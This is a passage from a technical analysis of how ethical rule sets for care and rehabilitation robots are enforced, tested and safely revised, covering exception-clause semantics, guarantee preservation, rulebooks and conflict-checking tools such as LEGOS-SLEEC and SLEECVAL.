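De Sanctis and colleagues describe what the enforcer does in terms of three regions. The system, meaning the robot and its surroundings, is in the ethics-respectful region when no rule applies. It enters the ethics-critical region when a rule's condition becomes true, for example when lunch starts and a patient isn't ready. The robot then has an obligation, and fulfilling it should bring the system back to the respectful region. In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and the system cannot return from it. The system can end up there because the robot has no rules, because its rules leave something out, or because it fails to do what they require.

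The scheme usefully describes the enforcer's job, but its regions depend on the rule set as well as on events in the ward. If the centre deleted the mealtime rule, a patient who missed lunch would no longer trigger anything, and the enforcer would treat the situation as respectful. De Sanctis and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that the rules are complete, and they class an incomplete set as ethics-disregarding. The enforcer cannot check completeness, so people have to judge it again whenever they remove a rule.

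Fulfilling an obligation also doesn't always end the situation that triggered it. After the robot informs the nurse about a patient in REM sleep, the patient is still asleep and not ready for lunch, so the condition for the critical region remains true until the nurse acts or mealtime ends. A designer who wants the robot to return to the respectful region has to record that it has already informed the nurse, or accept that some obligations only pass the problem to a person.

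### What the tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system with all nine rules for the rehabilitation robot. They generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and worked out in advance which obligations each case should produce. A small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 4, supplied the simulated conditions, while the enforcement software ran on a separate workstation connected by Wi-Fi. The system produced the expected obligations in all 750 cases.

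The measured delay between a change in conditions and the robot receiving its obligation averaged 76.1 milliseconds, with a maximum of 104. Executing the rule model took 1.68 milliseconds on average, and most of the remaining time went on the enforcer's other work and on passing messages between components. The slowest steps mostly came at the start of a run, probably because the server was still warming up, so a newly uploaded rule set may also respond slowly at first. These delays are negligible for a rule that allows five minutes to wake a patient.

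A rule set that people keep revising is likely to grow, because they add clauses more readily than they remove them. To test larger sets, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial models with between 10 and 60 rules and between 2 and 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. The server's execution time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, but generally stayed under 300 milliseconds for models with up to about 300 clauses. The rehabilitation robot's rules contain 23 clauses, so the centre could add many more before speed became a problem.

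They also ran part of the system on a real ARI humanoid, using a rule about exercise. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a one-minute rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them, and if it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen whether they want to rest, stop or continue. The robot acted correctly for the conditions. The demonstration left out the one-minute rest because the prototype has no time limits.

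These results show that the robot follows its rules as the engineers encoded them, but not that the rules are right or that the encoding means what a nurse would expect. For example, the published code for a rule with two exception clauses reaches the second only if the condition of the first also holds. If the mealtime rule follows the same pattern, the robot will remind an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia to eat but won't alert the nurse. A test that assumed the same pattern would count this as correct.

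The tests also provide little evidence about changing the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues write that the rules are easy to modify, and the architecture supports this, since loading a new file doesn't require changes to the other components. But they loaded each model before its test cases began, and they report no test in which they replaced the rules during operation. The 110 artificial models show that the server can execute many different rule sets one after another, but not what happens if a new file arrives partway through a task, such as four minutes into an attempt to wake a patient.

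### When the robot gets the context wrong

All three designs rely on the robot having correct information about its surroundings. If the smartwatch records light sleep as REM sleep, the robot lets the patient sleep and informs the nurse, which is what its rule requires for REM sleep. The 750 tests couldn't reveal such errors, because De Sanctis and colleagues supplied the conditions directly. They chose the TurtleBot partly so that a robot's perception would not affect the results. Dennis lists how to get the information needed to begin ethical reasoning as an open question for the whole field.

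Missing information can be as dangerous as wrong information. JUNO treats any statement it has no evidence for as false, a common convention in logic programming that works well when the sensors are reliable. But if the care robot did the same and a patient's smartwatch lost its connection, "at risk of hypoglycaemia" would become false just when the robot had no data to assess the risk. It would be safer to treat a lost signal as a separate condition, for example with a clause that has the robot inform the nurse if it has received no glucose reading for ten minutes.

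In other cases the sensor is accurate but the condition is a poor proxy. One rule requires the firefighting drone to sound an alarm when an operator starts its camera, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home. The rule imposes no obligation above 35 °C, because De Sanctis and colleagues take the heat as evidence of a fire. On a hot afternoon, the drone could meet that condition without any fire, and the rule would no longer require it to fly home when a person is nearby.

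Readings that hover around a threshold cause a different problem. The rehabilitation robot, for example, has a 26 °C limit for exercising with the door closed. Suppose a patient prefers privacy and the thermometer reads 25.8, 26.1, 25.9, 26.2 and 25.7 over a few minutes. The readings cross the limit four times although the room has barely changed, and the robot might close the door, ask to open it, and then close it again. Its actions could even prolong the cycle, since closing the door may warm the room and opening it may cool it.

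Sama, Rosenblum and colleagues, in *Model-Based Fault Detection in Context-Aware Adaptive Applications*, studied a similar problem in mobile phone applications. A stream of changing context values can push such an application into a configuration its developers never wanted, and ordinary testing doesn't easily reveal this. The researchers modelled the adaptive behaviour as a finite set of states with transitions between them and searched this model for faults. The same approach would suit a care robot, because engineers can search a model for sequences of readings that make the robot switch back and forth.

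The usual remedy for flicker is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to enter a state and another to leave it. If the room becomes "too warm" at 26 °C and stops being too warm only below 25 °C, the five readings above produce one change rather than four. The robot has to remember which state it was in, because a reading of 25.5 °C can now count either way. Engineers have to include that memory in the model when they prove anything about the rule.

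Another remedy is for the robot to act on a reading only after it has lasted for some time, but the right delay depends on the condition. Waiting two minutes before deciding that a room is warm does little harm. For hypoglycaemia, the robot should alert the nurse at the first low reading and require several normal ones before it treats the danger as over. This may cause false alarms. If there are too many, nurses may start to ignore the robot, so the centre would need to measure how often false alarms occur.

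### Fuzzy norms

Assadi and Inverardi partly solve the problem of sharp boundaries with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They apply it to the last clause of the curtain rule, under which the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user who is "highly distressed".

The method first assigns the user's age, heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature to one or more categories each. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate below 60 is low, one between 90 and 153 is medium, and one above 180 is high. A rate of 75 falls between low and medium, so it might count as half of each. A table then rates each of the 81 combinations of categories as low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress.

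The robot then calculates how well the user fits each combination. The weight w of a combination is the lowest of its four grades, and the final score is a weighted average:

D* = Σ(Dᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the distress score for combination i. In the example, D* is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 threshold for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains.

Grading makes the robot less sensitive to small errors. If sensor noise moves a heart-rate reading from 89 to 91, the score changes slightly instead of a condition switching from false to true. But the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, and it decides using a fixed threshold of 0.6. A score that moves between 0.59 and 0.61 would cause the same flicker as a room at 26 °C, so a fuzzy rule needs hysteresis too.

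The designers also have to justify the cutoff. If only medium and high distress contributed to the score of 0.635, medium would have 55% of the weight and high 45%. Calling the result "high" is reasonable if the designers would rather open the curtains too often than too rarely, but they can't derive that preference from the calculation.

Large sensor errors are still a problem. Because each weight is the lowest of four grades, a heart-rate sensor that slips off and reads zero would remove every combination with a medium or high heart rate, however alarming the other signs were. Exercise also raises heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, so a healthy patient in a rehabilitation centre might look distressed after a hard session. Assadi and Inverardi report no test on a robot, so it is unclear how often such errors would occur.

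### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ most in which changes are cheap.

| Design | Cheap to change | What must be rebuilt for other changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard formulas | Values, goals and background facts for any context the system can already recognise | The causal model, the list of actions, and the detection of new contexts | A proof that two versions of a smart home attempt to evacuate when they believe there is a fire |
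| Code layers | The conditions under which the robot uses a version of a task that already exists | The code for each new behaviour, in every task it affects | None reported |
| Separate enforcer | Any rule that combines existing conditions and actions | The monitor for new conditions, and the executor for new actions | 750 correct cases with simulated conditions, and a partial demonstration on a humanoid |

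The enforcer is the best fit for the rehabilitation centre. Most changes its physicians are likely to want, such as deleting the REM clause or reordering clauses, involve only things the robot can already detect and do. Experts can also inspect the whole rule set in one file, whereas with code layers they would have to check every task. The main drawback is that the robot depends on a separate program for its ethical behaviour. In the tests, that program ran on another computer. With the same setup, a robot that lost its connection at lunchtime would receive no obligations. The centre should therefore run the enforcer on the robot itself, or program the robot to call a nurse when it loses contact.

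Some changes, however, should not require uploading a new model. The engineers could make the 26 °C limit an input, like the temperature, so that the nurse in charge can adjust it. A patient's preference for silence can be an input too.

The other two designs could still be useful in such a robot. If its planner already weighs costs and benefits, guards could adjust the weights for day and night. Layers would suit tasks that the robot must perform in several ways, such as waking a patient who is hard of hearing. The enforcer would control whether the robot wakes the patient, and the layers would control how.

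Rules are harder to replace when the robot has also been trained on them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a process in which an assistive robot learns from examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour, such as responses to a fall with and without the user's assent. The same rules then act as guardrails while the robot operates, and people can revise, extend or temporarily override them. Revising a guardrail takes far less work than retraining, but the robot's training would still reflect the old rule. The robot might keep proposing the old behaviour, and the guardrail would have to block it each time until someone retrained the robot.

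## Working out what a rule change does to a guarantee

With a separate enforcer, the rehabilitation centre can change the mealtime rule by uploading a new file. Its engineers can then compare the behaviours that the old and new rule sets permit to see which proofs still hold, so they often don't need to prove every guarantee again.

### Adding and removing whole rules

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines what a rule set permits. It describes a run of the robot as a trace, a sequence of moments, each with a time, the events that occur then, and the values the robot measures. A trace fulfils a rule if the robot meets the obligation every time the rule applies. The rule set permits exactly the traces that fulfil all its rules.

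Let B(R) be the set of traces that rule set R permits and that the robot can produce in the surroundings its engineers have assumed. We represent a property φ by the set of traces in which it is true. R guarantees φ if B(R) ⊆ φ, meaning that every trace in B(R) has the property.

Suppose the centre adds a separate rule r, such as "knock before entering a patient's room". A trace now has to fulfil r as well as the old rules, so

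B(R ∪ {r}) = B(R) ∩ B({r}) ⊆ B(R).

If every trace in a set has a property, so does every trace in any subset of it. All the old guarantees therefore still hold, whether they are safety or liveness properties.

However, the smaller set may leave the robot with nothing it is allowed to do. Suppose the centre adds a rule that the robot must not contact the nurses between 12:30 and 1 pm, so that they can have lunch undisturbed. When a patient is in REM sleep at 12:30, the mealtime rule requires the robot to inform the nurse and the new rule forbids it. No trace fulfils both rules, so B(R) no longer contains any trace in which a patient is in REM sleep at lunch. The statement that the robot informs the nurse about such patients is then vacuously true of every permitted trace, as is any other statement about what the robot does for them.

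A set of SLEEC rules seldom rules out every trace, because a trace in which no rule ever applies satisfies them all. But if the engineers assume that some patient is in REM sleep at the start of lunch every day, B(R) is empty, and every property holds along with its opposite. On the ward, the robot still meets the sleeping patient and breaks one rule or the other. A proof made after adding a rule is therefore only useful if the robot has a permitted action in every situation it may face. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that searches rule sets for such conflicts.

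The result also depends on how the engineers model a robot that has no permitted action. If their model discards runs in which this happens, any guarantee is vacuously true of those runs. If it keeps them and has the robot stand still, "never wake a patient in REM sleep" still holds but "eventually get word to a nurse" fails.

Adding a rule can also take away something the robot should be able to do. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't stay for half an hour, even if that would be kinder. Adding the rule about leaving breaks no guarantee, because a guarantee holds in every permitted trace and the new rule only removes traces. But the robot can stay only if at least one permitted trace has it staying,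 and the new rule may remove every such trace.

Removing a separate rule does the reverse. B(R) grows or stays the same, so the robot keeps all its options, but the newly permitted traces may lack a property that all the old ones had. A guarantee φ still holds if its proof used only a group of rules S and all of S remains, because B(S) ⊆ φ and any rule set that contains S permits no more than S does. The engineers should therefore record which rules each proof used, so that when somebody removes a rule, they only have to recheck the proofs that used it.

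Editing a rule amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one. For a simple deadline, the effect is easy to predict. Requiring the robot to open the curtains within 20 minutes instead of 30 permits fewer traces, so it counts as an addition. By contrast, a prohibition gets stricter as its period gets longer, so "do not open the curtains for 40 minutes" is stricter than the same rule with 30 minutes.

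Changing a deadline that has a fallback is less simple. The mealtime rule gives the robot five minutes to wake a patient before it alerts the nurse. Shortening this to three minutes rules out a trace in which the patient wakes after four minutes and the robot does not alert the nurse. It also permits a trace in which the robot alerts the nurse after three minutes. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the old rule did not accept that trace, because the fallback becomes due only when the first deadline passes. Neither rule's set of accepted traces contains the other's, so the engineers have to check any guarantee that depends on the timing.

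### Why exception clauses are different

Adding an exception clause looks like adding a rule, because the text gets longer. But the clause also weakens the rule it belongs to. Feng and colleagues' translation shows this by turning "do A, unless C, in which case do B" into two rules:

- if C is false, do A;
- if C is true, do B.

Before the change, the robot had to do A whether or not C was true. When C is true, the new clause requires the robot to do B instead of A. The change therefore removes some permitted traces and adds others, so the argument for separate rules no longer applies.

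Some clauses remove a requirement without replacing it. One rule in Feng and colleagues' paper requires a robot to start dressing the user within 10 minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. A robot that never helps anyone dress in a room with open curtains would comply with this rule, but would break it if the clause were removed.

Such a clause doesn't forbid the original action either. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". This leaves open whether Ana attends when she is in Rome, since she might do so remotely. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they translate "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ". On this translation, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" permits the robot to open them even when the user is undressed. To guarantee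 that the curtains stay closed then, the designers have to write that obligation into the clause, as in the full curtain rule.

### Two readings of a chain of exceptions

A rule with a single exception is clear once translated, but the mealtime rule has three exceptions. Its conditions are that the patient is not ready (C0), is asleep (C1), is in REM sleep (C2), and is at risk of hypoglycaemia (C3). The papers on SLEEC rules contain two accounts of how a chain of exceptions works.

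Under the chain reading, the robot works down the list, stops at the first false condition, and follows the clause just before it. Under the last-match reading, it follows the last clause whose condition is true, even if earlier conditions are false.

De Sanctis and colleagues write that the last clause takes priority, which suggests the last-match reading, but their formula and code use the chain reading. Their two worked examples fit both readings because the earlier conditions are true in each. Casadei and colleagues write that the active clause is the last one whose condition holds, but their formula also requires every earlier exception to hold.

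Both papers cite Troquard and colleagues, whose formal definition adopts the chain reading. The difference comes from where they put the brackets. For a rule with two exceptions, the options are:

- **Chain:** O0 unless C1, in which case (O1 unless C2, in which case O2)
- **Last-match:** (O0 unless C1, in which case O1) unless C2, in which case O2

Here O0, O1 and O2 are the obligations. If C1 is false and C2 is true, the chain version requires O0, because the robot never reaches the inner brackets. The last-match version requires O2. Troquard and colleagues mention the last-match version in a footnote as a possible alternative, and Feng and colleagues adopt it.

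The two readings give the same result in the usual curtain example. They could differ only for a user who is dressed and highly distressed. In that case, the chain reading applies the default and the last-match reading applies the final clause, but both result in opening the curtains. The mealtime rule gives different results under the two readings, as the following table shows for a patient who is not ready to eat. "Inform" means a routine message to the nurse, and "alert" means a request for immediate help.

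| Patient's state | Chain, current rule | Last-match, current rule | Chain, REM clause deleted | Last-match, REM clause deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, no risk | Remind | Remind | Remind | Remind |
| Awake, at risk of hypoglycaemia | Remind | Alert nurse | Remind | Alert nurse |
| Asleep but not in REM, no risk | Wake | Wake | Wake | Wake |
| Asleep but not in REM, at risk | Wake | Alert nurse | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |
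| In REM sleep, no risk | Let sleep, inform nurse | Let sleep, inform nurse | Wake | Wake |
| In REM sleep, at risk | Alert nurse | Alert nurse | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |

The readings of the current rule disagree in two of the six cases, and the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia in both. On the chain reading, the robot alerts the nurse about an at-risk patient only if the patient is also in REM sleep. This is probably unintended, since De Sanctis and colleagues justify the clause as a way to minimise the harm of hypoglycaemia.

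But the chain reading suits some other rules. The exercise rule from the humanoid demonstration, for example, ends with a clause that suspends the session and alerts the nurse if the patient has physical problems. De Sanctis and colleagues intend this clause to apply only after the robot has encouraged the patient, so that it can tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem. But this means that a patient who completes her repetitions and then has a physical problem gets the next exercise. They acknowledge this type of risk and say that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems.

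Casadei and colleagues' version of the curtain rule also works better as a chain. Its final clause tells the robot to warn a distressed user before opening the curtains. The warning makes sense for someone undressed, but on the last-match reading, a distressed user who is dressed would get it too.

Assadi and Inverardi avoid "unless" because they think it causes logical inconsistencies. They write rules in the form "if ..., else if ..., else ...", where the robot follows the first true condition. If the centre copied the mealtime conditions into this form in their present order, "not ready" would come first, and the robot would give a reminder in all six cases. Putting the most urgent condition first avoids this: if at risk, alert the nurse; else if in REM sleep, let the patient sleep and inform the nurse; else if asleep, wake the patient; else remind them. This order gives the same results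 as the last-match reading.

The centre should use the last-match reading throughout. It can still express rules like the exercise rule by repeating the earlier conditions in the later clause, as in "the patient has physical problems and the robot has already encouraged her". Whichever reading the centre chooses, its analysis tools and its enforcer must use the same one. If its engineers analysed the mealtime rule with Feng and colleagues' tool and then ran it on De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer, they could correctly prove that every at-risk patient gets a nurse, yet the robot would give those who are awake only a reminder.

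### What happens when the physicians delete the REM clause

The last two columns of the table show the effect of deleting the REM clause. On the last-match reading, the robot now wakes a patient who is in REM sleep and not at risk. This is the change the physicians wanted, and nothing else changes. On the chain reading, the robot also stops waking an at-risk patient in lighter sleep and alerts the nurse instead. Nobody asked for this second change, and the deleted clause didn't mention hypoglycaemia.

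The effect on guarantees also depends on the reading. One example is the guarantee "if a patient who is not ready for lunch is at risk of hypoglycaemia, the robot directly alerts the nurse", where "directly" excludes an alert that comes only after five minutes of trying to wake her. On the last-match reading, the guarantee holds in all three relevant cases, before and after the deletion. On the chain reading, it fails under both rule sets, because the current rule satisfies it in only one of the three cases and the shortened rule in two.

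Because the deletion accidentally improves matters on the chain reading, engineers could then prove that the robot directly alerts the nurse about every *sleeping* patient at risk. That guarantee would fail if the nurse in charge later restored the REM clause, even though she would only be returning to a rule set that the centre had already approved.

Reordering has a similar effect. Suppose the centre swaps the REM and hypoglycaemia clauses. Under the last-match reading, one case changes, and the robot now sends the nurse a routine message instead of an alert when an at-risk patient is in REM sleep. Under the chain reading, three cases change. For example, the robot now wakes a patient who is in REM sleep and not at risk, because "at risk" is false and the robot never reaches the REM clause. This breaks the guarantee that the robot never wakes a patient in REM sleep, even though the REM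 clause is still in the rule.

In general, on the last-match reading, deleting a clause can change what the robot must do only when that clause's condition is true and all later conditions are false. On the chain reading, deleting a clause can change what the robot must do whenever all earlier conditions are true and either the deleted clause's condition or the next one is true, but not both. The deleted clause's own condition may therefore be false, which is how removing a clause about REM sleep affected a patient who wasn't in it. Inserting a clause can change the same cases, in the opposite direction.

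This locality saves work because rechecking everything can be slow. Six cases fit in a table, but if each of the 23 clauses in the robot's full rule set had its own independent condition, there would be 2²³ (about 8.4 million) combinations. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means every known method can require a very long search in the worst case. Modern solvers are often much faster than that and should be able to handle a set of this size.

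The position of a clause also affects the rules the centre wants to lock. On the chain reading, the hypoglycaemia clause depends on every clause before it, even when it comes last. If a patient could insert a clause about quiet just above it, the alert would depend on whether she had asked for quiet.

A safer solution is to take the alert out of the chain and make it a separate fixed rule: "if a patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, alert the nurse". The guarantee then follows from that rule alone, so it still holds after any edit to the mealtime rule, on either reading. The engineers still have to check that no other rule forbids the alert, which would bring back the vacuous proofs described above.

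Each case in the table is also a snapshot, and a patient's condition may change within minutes. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the exceptions depend on the values at the moment of the trigger. If a patient is asleep and not at risk at 12:30, the robot has to wake her, and that obligation doesn't change if her glucose drops at 12:32. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer re-evaluates the rules whenever a condition changes, so it could respond to the drop. Anyone proving a property of the hypoglycaemia alert has to state which method the robot uses.

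### Ranking behaviours with rulebooks

So far, each trace has been either permitted or forbidden. Another approach is to rank behaviours, so that the robot always has a least bad option. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) develops this approach for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In this system, a rule is a function that gives each behaviour a violation score, where 0 means full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs unranked.

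Behaviour x is at least as good as behaviour y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x scores better. So a lower-priority rule can never outweigh a higher-priority one, however large the difference in scores.

The care robot's rulebook might contain three rules. The top rule counts the minutes that an at-risk patient goes without a nurse alert. One of the two lower rules counts awakenings from REM sleep, and the other counts minutes of delay to lunch. These two are not ranked against each other. Suppose a patient with normal glucose is in REM sleep at lunchtime.

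| Behaviour | Minutes at risk without an alert | Awakenings from REM sleep | Minutes late for lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let her sleep | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Wake her and serve lunch | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Wake her but serve lunch late | 0 | 1 | 30 |

The last behaviour is worse than the other two. The rulebook doesn't rank "let her sleep" against "wake her and serve lunch", because each does better on one of the two unranked rules.

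Censi and colleagues allow three operations that refine a rulebook:

- **Priority refinement** ranks two rules that had no order between them. If sleep comes above punctuality, letting her sleep becomes the best behaviour. If punctuality comes first, waking her and serving lunch does.
- **Aggregation** merges two rules of equal rank into one. If the rules on sleep and punctuality had equal rank, the centre could add 20 points per awakening to the minutes of delay. The three behaviours would then score 30, 25 and 50. The merged score has to get worse whenever one of the original scores gets worse and the other doesn't improve.
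- **Augmentation** adds a rule below all the existing ones. A preference for quiet, for example, could decide between two ways of waking her that are equal in every other respect.

All three operations preserve every strict preference, so if the old rulebook ranked x above y, the new one does too. For instance, none of the operations can make "wake her but serve lunch late" the best choice, because the robot already has a better option.

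Any behaviour that lost to an alternative before a refinement still loses to that alternative afterwards, so the set of best behaviours can shrink but not grow. Any property that all the best behaviours shared before the refinement therefore still holds for all of them afterwards. The set also can't become empty, as long as the number of actions available to the robot is finite and at least one. Refinement therefore keeps the main benefit of adding a rule and avoids the vacuous proofs.

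The argument applies only if the available behaviours and existing scores stay the same. It doesn't cover deleting a rule, reversing a priority, or inserting a rule above an existing one. For example, if the centre put the preference for quiet at the top of the rulebook, the robot might choose not to alert the nurse about an at-risk patient.

Ranking also has a drawback, because the best available behaviour may not fulfil every rule. If the robot can't reach a nurse, its best option may still leave an at-risk patient without help, and the ranking doesn't mark that outcome as unacceptable. The centre would still need absolute limits, and a way for the robot to raise the alarm when it can't stay within them.

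### Removing a norm that follows from other norms

Deleting a rule has no effect if the remaining rules imply it. Feng and colleagues give an example with three rules about a user who asks for the curtains to be open:

- **Direct rule:** if the user isn't underdressed, open the curtains within 30 minutes of the request.
- **Signal rule:** when the user asks, signal that the curtains will open, unless the user is underdressed.
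- **Follow-up rule:** after signalling, open the curtains within 20 minutes.

The signal and follow-up rules together make the robot open the curtains within 20 minutes, so the direct rule is redundant. If the centre deletes it, B(R) doesn't change and every guarantee still holds. If staff no longer want the robot to have to open the curtains, the centre also has to remove the signal rule or the follow-up rule. Without the follow-up rule, the robot promises to open the curtains but may never do it. Removing the signal rule avoids this because the robot then makes no promise.

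Lawyers face the same problem when a legislature repeals a norm that other laws imply. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson studied such repeals, which lawyers call derogation, in *Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic* (1981). Their work with Peter Gärdenfors led to *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), whose account became the standard theory of how to give up a belief while keeping as many others as possible.

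In the theory, the first step in removing a norm is to find every subset of the original norms that doesn't imply it but would if any other original norm were added. The curtain example has two such subsets, one containing only the signal rule and the other only the follow-up rule. Keeping either is a minimal change. The cautious choice is to keep only the rules in both, which here leaves none. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson represent the choice by a selection function, which picks the best subsets, and they keep only the norms those subsets share. Their logical requirements don't determine which subsets are best, so the removal has no unique result.

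A ranking of the norms can help the centre choose which rule to remove. Alchourrón and Makinson used a hierarchy of regulations to decide which subset to keep, and the centre already has a hierarchy of fixed rules, clinical rules and personal preferences. If the follow-up rule is fixed and the signal rule is a preference, the centre should remove the signal rule. If both have the same rank, somebody has to decide, and should compare the guarantees that would be lost under each option. If fixed rules alone imply the unwanted norm, nobody can remove it during operation.

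Reversing such a change can also go wrong. The 1985 theory has a principle called recovery, which says that if people give up a belief and then accept it again, they get back everything they believed before. This works for sets of beliefs that already include all their logical consequences, but not for a short list of written rules. If the centre deletes the direct and signal rules and later puts back only the direct rule, the robot has to open the curtains again but doesn't have to signal first. To undo a change, the centre should restore the whole saved rule set.

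It makes sense to keep a redundant rule when it states an important guarantee directly, as the separate rule on hypoglycaemia does. Feng and colleagues recommend finding and removing unnecessary rules to make a rule set simpler to review. But in their example, the direct rule stops being redundant if the follow-up limit rises from 20 minutes to 40. A centre that had deleted the direct rule would then lose the 30-minute guarantee.

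### What to recheck after each change

The following table assumes that the robot's other software and its surroundings stay the same.

| Type of change | Guarantees kept | Guarantees to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Add a separate rule, or shorten a deadline that has no fallback | All | None, but check that the robot has a permitted action in every situation and can still do what it needs to |
| Remove a separate rule | Those whose proofs didn't use it | All others |
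| Remove a redundant rule | All | None now, but later changes to the rules that imply it may matter more |
| Change a deadline that has a fallback | Those whose proofs work for any time limit | Those that depend on when the robot acts or calls for help |
| Add, delete or edit an exception clause, last-match reading | Those about situations in which the clause's condition is false, in both its old and new wording | Those about situations in which it is true |
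| Add, delete or edit an exception clause, chain reading | Those about situations in which an earlier condition in the same rule is false | All others that depend on the rule, including those about unrelated conditions |
| Swap two neighbouring clauses, last-match reading | Those about situations in which at most one of the two conditions is true | Those about situations in which both are true |
| Swap two neighbouring clauses, chain reading | Those about situations in which an earlier condition is false, or both swapped conditions are | All others that depend on the rule |
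| Refine a rulebook | All those about every best behaviour | None, if the available behaviours and existing scores are unchanged |
| Remove a norm that other rules imply | Those whose proofs used none of the deleted rules | All others, separately for each way of removing it |

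## Checking the new rule set for conflicts and gaps

Rechecking guarantees covers only the properties that engineers have written down. A new rule set may also contain unnoticed contradictions or permit behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Researchers have built tools that search for such faults automatically, and the rehabilitation centre could run one each time it changes a rule.

### Five faults in a rule set

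*LEGOS-SLEEC* presents a tool that looks for five faults. Some of them occur in the rules of ALMI, the home-care robot that Calinescu and colleagues use as their example. ALMI has wheels and an arm. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and it calls for help in an emergency. Two of its rules are about emergencies:

- **Smoke rule:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
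- **Fall rule:** when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

These rules have a situational conflict, which means they contradict each other only in some circumstances. Suppose the user falls and refuses help at minute 0, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids one until minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues write that an alarm within three minutes of the fall causes the conflict, but with the time limits in their rules, only an alarm within the first two minutes does. After a later alarm, the robot still has time to call once the ban ends.

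A vacuous conflict occurs when a rule can never apply without the robot breaking some rule. For example, one rule might require a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed, while another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request. The robot must then break one of these rules whenever a dressed user asks.

A rule is redundant if the others imply it, as the signal and follow-up rules implied the direct rule about opening the curtains.

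A rule set is over-restrictive if it prevents the robot from doing something it needs to do. ALMI's fall rule also has this fault. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot from promptly calling for help when the person may urgently need it.

Finally, a rule set is insufficient if the robot can obey every rule and still do something that people want to prevent. For instance, if the centre deletes the REM clause, the mealtime rule no longer stops the robot from waking patients in REM sleep.

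Adding a separate rule only narrows what the robot may do, so it can cause every fault except insufficiency. Removing a rule mainly causes insufficiency, and can't cause a vacuous conflict, redundancy or over-restrictiveness.

However, removing a rule can expose a situational conflict. Suppose the care robot must stay with a patient throughout an exercise session and must also leave to fetch lunch at 12:30. These two rules never conflict while a third rule forbids sessions at lunchtime. If the centre deletes the third rule, the other two will conflict whenever a session is still running at 12:30. Adding or removing an exception clause can cause any of the five faults, since it permits some behaviours and forbids others.

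### Searching for a run that obeys the rules

LEGOS-SLEEC translates the rules into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "every" object and "some" object. In the version that Feng and colleagues developed, each event is an object with a time, and the conditions that the robot measures are values at that time. The smoke rule becomes:

∀ alarm a, ∃ call c: a.time ≤ c.time ≤ a.time + 2

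In words, every alarm is followed by a call within two minutes. The tool then adds a statement, which depends on the fault it is checking for, to the translated rules and passes everything to a satisfiability checker. The checker either finds a run of the robot that makes all the statements true or proves that no such run exists.

| Fault | What the tool asks | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
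| Vacuous conflict | Can the robot obey every rule in a run where this rule applies? | No |
| Redundancy | Can the robot break this rule while obeying all the others? | No |
| Over-restrictiveness | Can the robot obey every rule and do what we need? | No |
| Insufficiency | Can the robot obey every rule and do what we want to prevent? | Yes |

For insufficiency, the diagnosis is the run that the checker finds, which shows how the unwanted behaviour could happen. The other three faults have no such run, so the tool works backwards through the proof to find which parts of the rules the proof used.

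Suppose one rule requires a reminder within 10 minutes of mealtime, and another requires one within 20 minutes if the patient takes insulin. To test whether the second rule is redundant, the tool assumes that a patient on insulin gets no reminder within 20 minutes of mealtime. The first rule requires a reminder by minute 10, which contradicts this assumption, so the second rule is redundant. The tool highlights the parts of the rules that the proof relies on: the shared trigger, the reminder and the two time limits. It doesn't highlight the insulin condition, so a nurse can see that the condition makes no difference.

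Situational conflicts are harder to search for because the tool has to find a situation from which every possible continuation breaks a rule. That condition can't be expressed as a single query about whether some run exists, so Feng and colleagues look for a rule that starts to apply when its obligation is already blocked. In the ALMI example, the user's refusal at minute 0 creates a ban that lasts until minute 4. When the alarm sounds at minute 1, the ban covers the whole period in which the robot could make the required call, and the robot has no other way to obey the fall rule. The tool reports the conflict, the sequence of events that leads to it, and the clauses responsible.

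This method doesn't produce false conflicts, but it can miss real ones. Feng and colleagues exclude what they call transitive conflicts, in which nothing is blocked when the rule starts to apply and the contradiction emerges only from what follows.

### Running two rules together until they deadlock

Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023) used a different approach in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*. Their tool, SLEECVAL, translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a mathematical language for systems that interact over time. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. SLEECVAL takes two rules that mention the same event and runs their processes side by side, so that the shared event can happen only when both processes allow it. A model checker then searches for a deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen.

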